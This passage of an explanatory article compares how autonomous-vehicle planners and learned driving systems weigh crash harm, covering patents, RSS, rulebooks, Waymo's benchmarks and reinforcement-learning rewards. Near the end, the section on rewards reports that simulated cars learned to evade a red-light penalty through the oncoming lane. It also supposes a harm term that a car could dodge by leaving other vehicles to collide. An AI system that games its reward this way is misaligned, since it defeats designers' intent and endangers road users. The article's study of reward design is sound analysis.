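The total is lower if the car gives the careful rider less room. The equality term adds to this problem, because moving over also narrows the difference between the two risks from 30 to 14. The worst-off term makes no difference, since the most severe possible injury is the same in both positions. Only the responsibility term favours the middle position. If the law requires helmets and the rider without one has an r of 0.3, the totals become 106 for the middle position and 109 for the one closer to the careful rider. The equality term still favours moving over, so the result again depends on the weights.

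The Munich planner avoids the problem more simply, because its injury formula has no input for a helmet and so assigns both riders the same harm. Leaving out this information is crude, but it stops the car from penalising people for protecting themselves. It is then unclear why a car's bodywork should count when a helmet does not. Most people would want a car to leave more room for a cyclist than for a lorry, so the formula has to include some differences in protection. It also includes the vehicle's mass, so the owners of Lin's Volvo and Mini still fare differently because of the cars they chose.

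Goodall imagined a car that passes closer to pedestrians in poor districts because injuries there lead to smaller court settlements. Suppose that giving a pedestrian more room costs two cents in delay and reduces the chance of injuring her by one in ten million. If the average settlement is $400,000, the car moves over because the extra room saves an expected four cents, but if the average is $100,000, it stays where it is because the expected saving is only one cent.

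None of the fairness terms would correct this, because they compare people in the same scene, and pedestrians in different districts never appear together. The protection has to come from the definition of harm. MAIS3+ measures injury, not money, so the same impact counts equally in a rich street and a poor one. A single maximum acceptable risk for every district would also help, because no local saving could justify exceeding it.

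A third objection is that minimising harm can draw in people who had nothing to do with the emergency. Hübner and White raise it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) against a 2017 argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Nobody knows whether they will be the passenger, cyclist or pedestrian in a future crash. Gogoll and Müller reasoned that a self-interested person should therefore give each position the same probability and choose the rule with the best average outcome, which is to minimise total harm.

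Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would justify the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery". In this 1975 thought experiment, doctors kill a healthy person chosen at random whenever the organs would save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of survival improves, yet hardly anyone would accept the scheme. Hübner and White conclude that averaging over possible positions wrongly leaves out whether a person was already in danger. They would let a car minimise harm among the people involved in a crash but give special protection to uninvolved people.

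Hübner and White offer two definitions of "uninvolved", which can lead to different decisions. One follows Foot's distinction between harming people and failing to help them, and counts as uninvolved anyone who would be unaffected if the car took no action. The other draws on Thomson's work and is based on what people can reasonably expect. Under this definition, someone sitting outside a café is uninvolved because, unlike a driver in the next lane, they have not accepted the dangers of traffic. Hübner and White do not choose between the definitions.

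The choice of definition would affect what the taxi may do when it comes round a bend and meets a broken-down van. Minimising total harm sends it into the cycle lane, at an expected harm of 0.11. If taking no action means braking in its lane, the cyclist, the pedestrian and the people in the oncoming car are all uninvolved under Foot's distinction. The taxi may then hit only the van or the bollard, and the bollard has the lower expected harm, at 0.30. Under the definition based on expectations, the pedestrian on the pavement is uninvolved but the cyclist is not, having chosen to ride in traffic, so the taxi may still take the cycle lane. Protecting the cyclist under the stricter definition raises expected harm by 0.19 and places all of it on the passenger.

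Foot's version is also harder to apply to a car than to a person. A bystander at a railway switch can walk away, but a car's planner selects a trajectory in every cycle, even if that trajectory is braking. Hübner and White acknowledge that Foot saw her tram driver as choosing between two ways of killing people, which would make everyone in the taxi's path equally involved. Someone would have to specify a default action, and Davnall and Lawlor's argument for braking in lane is one way to justify it.

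The Munich terms give uninvolved people little protection. The total risk term treats them like anyone else, and the equality term can favour putting them at risk. In the earlier example, path B exposes two people whom path A would not endanger to a risk of 0.04, which is an improvement under the equality term. The small r that the planner gives to all motor vehicles slightly favours pedestrians, which resembles the definition based on expectations. But this is only a discount, and enough people in the vehicles would outweigh it.

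A firm rule would have to work as a constraint, which the Munich design could add as an extra level when it sorts trajectories. Engineers could not ban all risk to uninvolved people, because a car driving past a pavement always has a tiny chance of hitting someone on it. They would need either a second, much lower maximum risk for those people or a physical rule, such as never mounting the kerb. Hübner and White see an advantage in fixed rules, because other drivers can more easily anticipate a car that never leaves its lane than one that recalculates the best outcome every fraction of a second.

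## What have manufacturers put into their driving software?

The Munich researchers published their planner's code, so anyone can check how it weighs one person's risk against another's. Carmakers and taxi operators rarely publish theirs, so outsiders know about commercial software mainly from patents, research papers and company announcements. A patent shows that a company wanted to own an idea, but many patented ideas never reach a product. A research paper shows that engineers worked an idea out in detail. Only a statement that a named product uses the design, or a test of that product, is evidence of what the cars do on the road.

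Crash records cannot show which rules manufacturers have given their cars for choosing a path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS analysis, measured how often Waymo's cars crash, but many different rules could produce a low crash rate. In the Munich simulations, for example, even the selfish planner made other people safer.

No manufacturer appears to have confirmed that its cars add up the expected harm to everyone and take the path with the lowest total. Google patented two methods that contain parts of that calculation. Other companies have published designs that avoid it.

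### Google's patent on lane position

Dmitri Dolgov, later Waymo's co-chief executive, and Chris Urmson worked out how a car should position itself between the vehicles on either side. The US patent office granted them a patent on an early version (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013) and a second patent in July 2014. Goodall criticised the second patent for moving risk on to the people in a small car.

*Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014) describes a car that identifies everything near its path and estimates when it will be alongside each object. It then uses a database, based on human driving or official guidelines, to determine how much room to leave, and shifts its path within the lane. Lorries tend to wobble, so they get more room than small cars. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also get more, because a collision with them would have more severe consequences.

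Sometimes a gap is too narrow for the car to keep the distances specified in its database. Suppose a car 2 metres wide is driving between a lorry and a small car that are 3.6 metres apart, which leaves 1.6 metres of free space. If the database specifies 1.2 metres beside the lorry and 0.8 beside the small car, the gap is 0.4 metres too narrow. The car may keep its full distance from the lorry and leave the small car only 0.4 metres, or it may split the shortfall equally, leaving 1 metre beside the lorry and 0.6 beside the small car. Dolgov and Urmson let the planner give priority to the larger vehicle, or to a motorcycle over a small car.

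The method considers both how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do, but never multiplies them to calculate expected harm. The self-driving car gives the lorry more room because a collision with it is more likely, and gives the cyclist more room because a collision would do more damage. Moving towards the small car reduces total harm only if the risk from the lorry falls by more than the risk to and from the small car rises, and the method doesn't check whether it does. Goodall's worry about who bears the risk therefore still applies, but the patent is weak evidence that Google was minimising total harm.

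Dolgov and Urmson suggest treating the minimum distance from a pedestrian as a hard constraint that the planner may not break to save time, though it may reasonably break the minimum distance from a guard rail or a small vehicle. This limit resembles the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, but is set in metres. The first claim of a 2015 continuation, also called *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, covers sorting nearby vehicles into motorcycles, cars and trucks before choosing a position. Lin's objection to software that treats whole classes of vehicle differently applies to this sorting, which happens in ordinary driving.

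None of this shows that Google's or Waymo's cars ever positioned themselves this way, but Kia has put a simpler version in cars sold to the public. *Driving to one side within lane*, a page of a Kia owner's manual, explains that above 60 km/h the car steers away from a vehicle driving close to it. If vehicles are close on both sides, the car does not shift, whereas Dolgov and Urmson wanted the planner to choose between them.

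### Google's patent on getting a better view

A second Google patent, granted on the same day in July 2014, comes closer to the minimum-suffering objective because it does multiply probability by severity. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, imagine a car that has stopped behind a large lorry and cannot see the traffic light properly. It could move into the left-hand lane for a better view, but changing lanes carries risks of its own. They give each bad event a magnitude and a probability, and multiply the two to get a penalty:

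| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large lorry hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
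| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

For the vehicle approaching from behind, for example, the penalty is 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. If the car has no right turn planned, the penalties add up to 8.

Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points. The car has a 60% chance of reading it correctly from behind the lorry and a 90% chance from the other lane, so the better view is worth 30 points. Subtracting the risk cost of 8 leaves a score of 22, which is above the threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car needs to turn right at the light, the risk cost is 58 and the score is −28, so it stays where it is.

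The inventors offer these numbers only as an illustration, and they could not be realistic. Together, the four kinds of crash would happen about once in every 2,000 such lane changes. The car would keep its better view until the pedestrian's risk had risen thirteenfold, to about 1 in 7,700. A missed turn counts for more than all four crash risks combined. Still, the table shows how this kind of scoring explicitly weighs people's safety against other goals. Hitting one pedestrian is as bad as ten crashes from behind or 2,000 missed turns.

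Teller and Lombrozo also depart from the minimum-suffering objective in what they count. They assign magnitudes to events instead of people, so hitting a full bus could count the same as hitting a car with only a driver. They suggest a higher magnitude for hitting a police car or ambulance than for hitting other vehicles. They also count annoyance to passengers, which is undesirable but not an injury.

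The alternative version of the method also contains a slip. It rightly compares the risk of moving with the risk of staying put, since waiting behind a lorry has risks too. But in the worked example, the car subtracts the new risk from the current one. If the current risk is 5 and the new one is 8, the "risk cost" is −3, and subtracting −3 raises the score for moving, even though the move is more dangerous.

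In a continuation of the patent, Teller and Lombrozo (2015) let the car adjust a manoeuvre until its risk falls below a limit that depends on the value of the information to be gained. For instance, the car might shift within its lane instead of leaving it. Both patents are about gathering information, and neither covers what the car should do when a collision is unavoidable.

### What companies' own reports discuss

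In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho and colleagues (2021) compared the academic literature with business and technical reports from companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. Academic writing on the ethics of these cars was mostly about the trolley problem. The companies' reports did not discuss such dilemmas directly, although some passages hinted at concern about extreme situations. Academics and companies both prioritised safety and cybersecurity, and accepted that some crashes would still happen.

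Martinho and colleagues also concluded that companies seemed to favour designs that would minimise their liability. They inferred this from the reports' reliance on traffic rules, rapid investigation of crashes and collision avoidance. A company's reports are a poor guide to its source code, and a lawyer may well have removed anything about choosing victims. But the conclusion fits what several companies published about their planners, which assess who would be at fault in a crash before assessing how much harm it would do.

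### Mobileye's safe distances

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye set out the best-known of these designs, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to keep the car from ever causing a crash, though other people may still crash into it. It turns common-sense duties into formulas. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and if it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

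The duty not to hit anyone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the one in front. The formula assumes a reasonable worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind keeps accelerating at a during its response time, ρ, then brakes at b, less hard than it could. If d is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

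Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with a response time of half a second and a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The car behind covers about 14 metres before it starts to brake and 69 metres while braking. The front car needs 48 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore 14 + 69 − 48, or about 35 metres. At 50 km/h, the same assumptions give 14 metres.

These distances depend heavily on the assumptions. If b is 4 instead of 6, to allow for a wet road, the car must stay 69 metres back at 100 km/h, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. If engineers choose less cautious values, traffic flows better but the guarantee covers fewer emergencies. Whoever chooses a, b, B and ρ is therefore deciding how much safety to give up for convenience, though the public is less likely to notice a decision made this way.

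RSS does not estimate injuries, so it does not distinguish a minor crash from a fatal one. It tries to keep the car out of situations where it would have to choose between collisions. If everyone followed the rules and every sensor worked, there would be no collisions. When they do happen on real roads, RSS determines who was responsible. A driver who follows too closely and hits the car from behind is to blame, so RSS does not require the car to take his injuries into account. A planner that minimised suffering would count them like anyone else's.

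Mobileye says it builds RSS into its driving systems, which makes RSS better evidence of commercial practice than any of the patents. The Chinese company Baidu agreed in 2018 to add RSS to Apollo, its open-source driving software. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, took a similar approach. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, but leaves the values for others to set.

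### Rulebooks

RSS covers collisions, but a car must also obey traffic law, make progress and avoid making its passengers sick. These goals often conflict. Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a Boston company that later became part of Motional, proposed a way to rank them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. For example, a rule against leaving the lane might count the seconds the car spends over the line. The engineers then rank the rules, with human safety at the top and matters such as comfort near the bottom. One trajectory is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. Engineers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other and settle their order later to suit a particular country's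 law or driving habits.

A car might be stuck behind a parked delivery van, with a solid line on its left and an empty oncoming lane. If its software ranks staying in lane above making progress, the car waits for the van's driver to return. If the software ranks progress higher, the car checks that the oncoming lane is clear and goes round. Neither order endangers anyone, because the safety rule ranks above both.

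Ranking stops convenience from outweighing safety, as it can in a weighted sum like Teller and Lombrozo's. But it brings back the difficulty with lexicographic optimisation, because if the top rule covered every tiny risk to people, the car would never leave the kerb. Engineers have to decide what risk is small enough to ignore and write the top rule so that normal driving doesn't break it.

A rulebook can also include harm minimisation. Its top rule could be to minimise total expected harm, with every other consideration ranked below it. Or the top rule could forbid hitting a pedestrian, with a lower rule about occupied vehicles. Both rulebooks put human safety first, but they can send the car in opposite directions.

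Censi and colleagues stated directly that nuTonomy used rulebooks on the cars it was developing, but those were test cars in 2019, and the statement does not show how Motional's cars drive now. Motional's later patent, *Risk processing for vehicles having autonomous driving capabilities* (Chang, Weinstein and colleagues, 2021), covers a system that learns the places, times and types of road where crashes are more likely and changes the car's driving accordingly, for example by changing lanes or asking a remote operator to step in. The claims also allow the risk estimate to draw on the user's profile or social network, but they do not rank possible victims.

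### When a duty of care permits breaking a rule

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and colleagues at Ford looked to existing law to decide which driving rules may give way. Their paper, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), argues that society has already settled much of what drivers owe each other. Every driver has a duty of care towards other road users, which legislators have spelled out in traffic codes and courts have interpreted in individual cases. The paper argues that an automated car should take on the same duty.

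A driver usually fulfils that duty by following traffic rules, but occasionally the rules conflict with it. If an oncoming driver drifts into the car's lane, he has broken his duty to the people in the car. The car should then try to avoid him, and may cross a line or drive on to an empty shoulder to do so. But it may not endanger someone else, such as a cyclist on the shoulder, because it still owes her the same care as before.

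The duty of care handles the problem in Goodall's imagined lawsuit better than the traffic code does, because it gives the designer a reason for crossing a double yellow line. But it doesn't set the probability at which the other lane counts as clear. It also rules out trades that a harm minimiser would accept. If hitting the oncoming car would probably kill three people, and moving onto the shoulder would probably break the cyclist's arm, a planner that minimises suffering takes the shoulder, while one that follows the duty of care brakes and stays off it.

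Many people will prefer the second answer, since the cyclist did nothing to cause the danger. The same intuition led Hübner and White to protect uninvolved people, though their basis was philosophical rather than legal. The work remains a published proposal. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's driverless cars, closed in October 2022 before launching a commercial driverless service.

### Waymo's careful, competent driver

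Waymo has published more about how it tests its software than about how the software chooses a path. Its tests take severity into account. In simulations of fatal crashes, Waymo (2022) found that NIEON, the model of an attentive human, removed 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's software removed 93%. Both figures exceed the shares of crashes avoided, because braking made many of the remaining crashes less severe. The crashes that the software didn't avoid carried, on average, about 28% of the original average risk, compared with 43% for NIEON.

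NIEON mainly predicts when an attentive person would react. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a fuller model called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which it developed with Delft University of Technology and described in Nature Communications. ReD also predicts whether the person would then brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says that it uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, not to drive them.

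The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep events close to what they expect and prefer. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the research, describes how the model works. The simulated driver judges distance from how large the vehicle ahead looks and how fast it appears to grow. It predicts several things that vehicle might do next, assuming at first that the vehicle will obey the rules. As events depart from the simulated driver's plan, a measure of surprise builds up. When this measure reaches a threshold, the simulated driver considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

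In one simulation, the driver is following another car at 54 km/h with a gap of a second and a half when that car brakes hard. She needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to decide to act, and 0.2 to move her foot and press the pedal, so her car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds. At 90 km/h with a one-second gap, braking might not be enough, so she also steers into the opposite lane. That gap is 25 metres, which is less than the 30-metre minimum for that speed under the RSS values used earlier.

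The driver's idea of the best plan resembles a cost function. She prefers to keep her speed, stay in her lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, and leave a safety margin. She also prefers not to crash or, if she must, to crash at a lower speed relative to the other vehicle. Crashing more slowly reduces harm, but speed alone doesn't show how much harm a crash would do. Forced to choose by impact speed alone, she would hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h rather than a stationary car at 31 km/h. Schumann and colleagues did not test such a choice. Each of their three scenarios involves one other vehicle, which does not react to her actions.

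ReD also crashes in situations where people crash, as its designers intended. In one scenario, based on a driving-simulator study in Leeds, an oncoming car heads straight at the driver at an angle that leaves no obvious way to avoid a collision. Most of the study's participants hit the car, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6% of runs.

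Those two figures show how "no worse than a good driver" differs from "least harm". A car that crashed in 80% of these emergencies would beat the benchmark, even though a simulated driver with the same eyes and brakes could avoid a large share of the crashes by considering more options. A minimum-suffering planner would have to look for those options and always choose the best available action, even if the car already met the benchmark.

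The lower standard has practical advantages. Engineers can test it in simulation, a jury can understand it, and nobody has to say how many broken legs equal a death. According to the Italian site MotorBox, Waymo had already used an earlier model this way when it argued that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 22 km/h, rather than the car's 10. Waymo's software also beat NIEON in the 2022 simulations, which suggests that the company aims well above the benchmark. But beating a good driver on average doesn't settle whom the car endangers when it cannot avoid everyone. The announcement of ReD, like the reports that Martinho and colleagues reviewed, doesn't discuss that choice.

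### One emergency, several answers

These designs differ widely in the case of the taxi that comes round a bend and meets a broken-down van. The taxi could hit the van, cross into the oncoming lane, mount the pavement, steer into the bollard or take the cycle lane. The table shows the result of applying each design's published logic to the estimates given earlier. No company has said what its cars would do in this situation.

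| Design | What the taxi does | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-suffering objective | Takes the cycle lane | 0.11 |
| Mobileye's RSS | Brakes in lane and hits the van | 0.34 |
| Rulebook whose top rule is total harm | Takes the cycle lane | 0.11 |
| Rulebook that protects people outside vehicles first, then those in other vehicles | Steers into the bollard | 0.30 |
| Stanford and Ford's duty of care | Probably brakes in lane and hits the van | 0.34 |

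With the values used earlier, an RSS car that can see only 30 metres round the bend is limited to about 55 km/h, at which it can stop before it reaches the van. It would face this emergency only if something broke the assumptions, such as oil on the road. RSS then requires the taxi to avoid the crash only if it can do so without causing another. Every way round the van threatens somebody else or ends in the bollard, so the taxi brakes. Braking in a thousand such emergencies would result in about 100 deaths, compared with 20 if the taxi took the cycle lane, but it would mean that no cyclist was hit by a car swerving to save someone else.

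The duty of care gives much the same result, because the taxi may cross the solid line only if the oncoming lane is clear. Steering into the bollard is harder to rule out. It would spare the people in the van, who have done nothing wrong, but at five times the risk to the passenger, to whom the taxi also owes a duty.

Google's patents were not meant for emergencies, and the one on lane position doesn't cover an obstacle straight ahead. Applying the magnitudes from Teller and Lombrozo's table to the taxi gives a bad answer. If hitting the van counts as 10,000, like their crash from behind, staying in lane has a penalty of 10,000 because the impact is certain. Crossing the line brings a 20% chance of a head-on crash, which counts as 20,000, so its penalty is only 4,000 and the taxi would cross. The table makes a head-on crash twice as bad as a crash from behind, but in the taxi's case it is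 nearly six times as bad as hitting the van, so fixed penalties for types of crash can't replace an estimate of the harm in the particular crash.

Waymo's benchmark doesn't determine which action the taxi takes. If the modelled driver braked and hit the van, the taxi would pass by hitting the van, steering into the bollard or taking the cycle lane, because each would match or beat her on expected harm, even though they differ in who gets hurt.

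## Can a driving system that learns from data be given this objective?

Tesla uses a single neural network to drive its cars. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained why on X after a keynote in Honolulu in October 2025, which is online as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post that reproduces much of his text, quotes him: "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult. It is easier to learn them from data." Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* also quotes his remark that such cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", and reports his claim that training on human data gives them values aligned with ours.

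Elluswamy's example is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering the oncoming lane is usually dangerous, but here enough of the road ahead is visible to show that nothing is coming. He says a person finds this choice easy, but a programmer would struggle to write it down.

If a planner has a hand-written cost function, an engineer can find the weight on harm and change it. An end-to-end model has millions of parameters or more, and no single one sets the weight on a cyclist's injury. To make the model minimise suffering, engineers have to change its training examples or rewards, or add a separate program that checks its decisions.

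### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers show the network a recorded scene and it predicts the path the human driver took. A training program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many millions of adjustments, the network drives much like the people in the recordings.

The simplest measure of error ignores harm. A path 20 cm to the right of the human driver's counts as the same mistake whether there is a cyclist on that side or an empty verge. Engineers can still influence the result by choosing the training examples. Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers pass a cyclist at 1 metre and 30% at 1.5 metres. A network that minimises squared error will learn to pass at the average, 1.15 metres. If the engineers discard the close passes, it will learn to pass at 1.5 metres, even though nobody has specified how much a cyclist's injury should count. According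 to Teslarati, Tesla selects its training samples from the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, so whoever designs the selection also influences the priorities built into the car.

Severe crashes are extremely rare in such data. At an average of 30 mph and the American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about one death occurs for every 10 billion seconds of driving. Tesla's 500 years of driving a day would still include one or two deaths. But a car should not copy most of what those recordings show, because a driver's last second before a crash is often a panicked reaction, as Roy argued.

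Ordinary driving provides plenty of examples, but they show what people do rather than what they think is right. Drivers speed, follow too closely and squeeze past cyclists. Because they do this from inside a car, their habits probably reflect their own safety and hurry more than the risk to people outside. Elluswamy's argument is convincing for puddles, which drivers deal with often and usually sensibly, but it is much weaker for choosing which of two people to injure, which almost no driver has ever done deliberately.

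One objection in the blog is that a network may also learn the wrong reason for a sensible action. It might learn to steer away from any large, dark, shiny patch on the road, and then swerve around a sheet of black plastic.

Waymo now relies less on human examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its recordings of human drivers. An AI system called the Critic flags poor driving in the driverless records, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the car to learn from. The car's priorities then depend heavily on what Waymo sets the Critic to flag, which includes unsafe or illegal driving and uncomfortable braking. Jones reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) that the company published this account after several deadly incidents involving pets.

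### Rewards and penalties

Waymo also trains its cars by reinforcement learning. The car drives in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties for what it does, and gradually learns to increase its total score. Waymo's post does not give the amounts, but university researchers often publish theirs.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy one eventually. They used self-play, in which copies of the same network drive all the moving cars. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. If it hits another vehicle, it loses C(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is its speed in metres per second. C varies randomly from 0 to 1 between cars, so that the simulated traffic includes careful and careless drivers. The score also includes smaller terms for things like comfort and lane position.

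Changing C can make the car drive recklessly or stay parked. The table assumes a trip of eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, with a possible crash halfway at 36 km/h. A car at the start of training crashes on half its trips, and a trained car on one in a thousand. A completed trip earns 2 points and a parked car earns none. The table omits the smaller terms and includes two values of C far above the researchers' range.

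| C | Score for a trip with a crash | Beginner's average | Trained car's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −19 | −8.5 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | about −2 million | about −1 million | about −2,000 |

With C at 0.05, a crash deducts 0.1 points and the simulator lets the car drive on, so the car gains by crashing if that gets it to one more waypoint. With C at 10, a trained car still gains by driving, but a car that has just started training scores higher by standing still, so it may never get the practice it needs. C would have to be about a million for driving and parking to score the same at the human crash rate in the IIHS study, 4.06 crashes per million miles.

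*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared how nine published reward functions score a car that crashes halfway through its trip and one that stays parked. Seven gave the crashed car the higher score. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

Cars trained on rewards that penalise collisions only lightly do not necessarily crash often, because they usually give up little by avoiding a collision. But the size of the penalty affects how they drive. In the Tartu simulations, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision penalty (C) below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs of cars chosen at random would include such a car.

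Too much caution is also a problem in practice. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports that a controller for recovering from skids succeeded less often when its safety weight was raised. *CounterPlay* (2026) reports that cars kept giving way or running out of time even after 100 billion steps of simulated experience.

Some researchers therefore penalise standing still. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), the base penalty is 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a penalty of 10 for either crashing or stopping in the lane, so the penalty alone gives the car no reason to stop rather than crash. Knox and colleagues suggest a better solution, starting with a small collision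 penalty and increasing it to its proper value as the car improves.

Engineers can also leave the penalty adjustable after training. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) gave a network its reward weights as an input, alongside the traffic scene, and varied them throughout training. They then made the same network drive aggressively by reducing the collision weight from 3.0 to 0.2 and changing several others. With these settings, it tended to drive faster and overtake more. A regulator could in principle set the weight on harm in the same way, although the settings in the study did not always produce the intended behaviour.

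None of these penalties measures suffering. In the Tartu reward, the penalty for a crash at 72 km/h is only twice the penalty for one at 18 km/h, though the car has sixteen times the kinetic energy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that no safety standard it examined defines safety in a form that a reward function could use.

A car may also earn its reward in a way that nobody intended. The Tartu simulator penalised cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane. Some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. A badly written harm term could have a similar loophole. If it counted only collisions involving the car itself, the car could avoid the penalty by swerving and leaving two other vehicles to hit each other.

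### Training a car to limit harm

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, added an estimate of harm to a learned driver at TU Dresden. They took the delta-v formula and the terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off from the Munich planner, and combined them into a harm cost. Training then maximised

J − λ(D − η)

where J is the expected reward, D is the expected total harm cost and η is a limit chosen by the researchers. The training program raises λ while D exceeds the limit and lowers it when D is below. The researchers therefore choose how much harm cost to allow, and the program finds the weight needed to stay within it.

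The harm cost was close to zero in most moments of driving, so the program replayed the rare dangerous ones more often. The car was trained on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and tested on 75 others, all in simulation. The table shows average risk scores with the strictest limit, except in the first two rows, which are from versions trained without a limit.

| Training | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
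|---|---|---|
| No harm cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Harm cost subtracted from the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit on the car's own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit on the full harm cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Limiting the full harm cost reduced the risk to others by 82%, but limiting the car's own risk already reduced it by 75%. The Munich simulations showed the same pattern. The difference between the last two rows is small compared with the variation in the results, though limiting the full harm cost also left others at lower risk at both looser limits.

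In one scene, the car followed a cyclist along a two-way road with heavy traffic in the opposite lane. The car trained without a harm cost tried to squeeze past, while the one trained with the full limit stayed behind the cyclist. No rule required this, and the harm cost gave cyclists no extra weight.

The results are evidence that a learned driver can respond to a harm objective, but they don't show how many injuries it would prevent. Li and Okhrin assumed perfect perception and scored the cars with the same risk estimates they had used in training. They also didn't test an objective based on total harm alone, without the equality and worst-off terms. The ordinary reward gave 25 points for reaching the destination and took away 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Three arrivals therefore made up for five such collisions, so the limit has to provide most of the protection in this design.

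Engineers can add penalties to a driving system that has already learned by imitation. *MindDrive* (2025) did this with a model that processes images and language, penalising collisions, running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving the route. The model's driving score and success rate improved over the imitation-only baseline as the researchers added each penalty. But the collision penalty covered pedestrians and vehicles together, so the experiment tested crash avoidance more than how harm is distributed.

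The training method also affects how fast a car is moving when it hits something. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a model trained by imitation collided at an average of 5.27 m/s (19 km/h), compared with 1.95 m/s (7 km/h) for a version trained through self-play. The self-play version often got stuck behind other road users.

Human examples may still be useful, because a car that only maximises its reward can behave unexpectedly, as *SPACeR* (2025) warns. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) added 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps, and the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 28.9% to 16.8%. Training on more maps also improved safety, and the rate was 3.2% with 10,000 maps and no human driving.

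### Can anyone tell why it chose a path?

With a hand-written cost function, the engineer in Goodall's imagined lawsuit could show the jury the score of every trajectory the car rejected. An end-to-end model does not have to produce such scores. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as a reason not to go directly from camera images to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. The objection is sound, although Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in making it.

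Waymo uses a separate program to check every trajectory its driving model proposes. The program rejects any that break physical limits or traffic law, or that risk a collision. This check can establish that the car stayed within stated limits, regardless of how the model chose its path. It does not show why the model chose one permitted path over another, or that the path was the least harmful. Waymo describes the checker as AI-based too, so parts of it may be as hard to explain as the driving model.

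Checks of this kind help least when a collision is unavoidable, because every trajectory then fails. Distelzweig and colleagues combined a rule-based planner with a learned one. The learned planner takes over only when all 15 of the rule-based planner's proposed trajectories would crash, leave the road or make no progress. The system then scores eight of the learned planner's suggested actions, and any action that leads to an at-fault collision scores zero. If all eight do, they score the same even if one would break someone's arm and another would kill someone. An engineer could replace the zero with an estimate of harm, because Waymo's model and others like it also output a list of nearby objects, and a program could apply an injury formula to that list.

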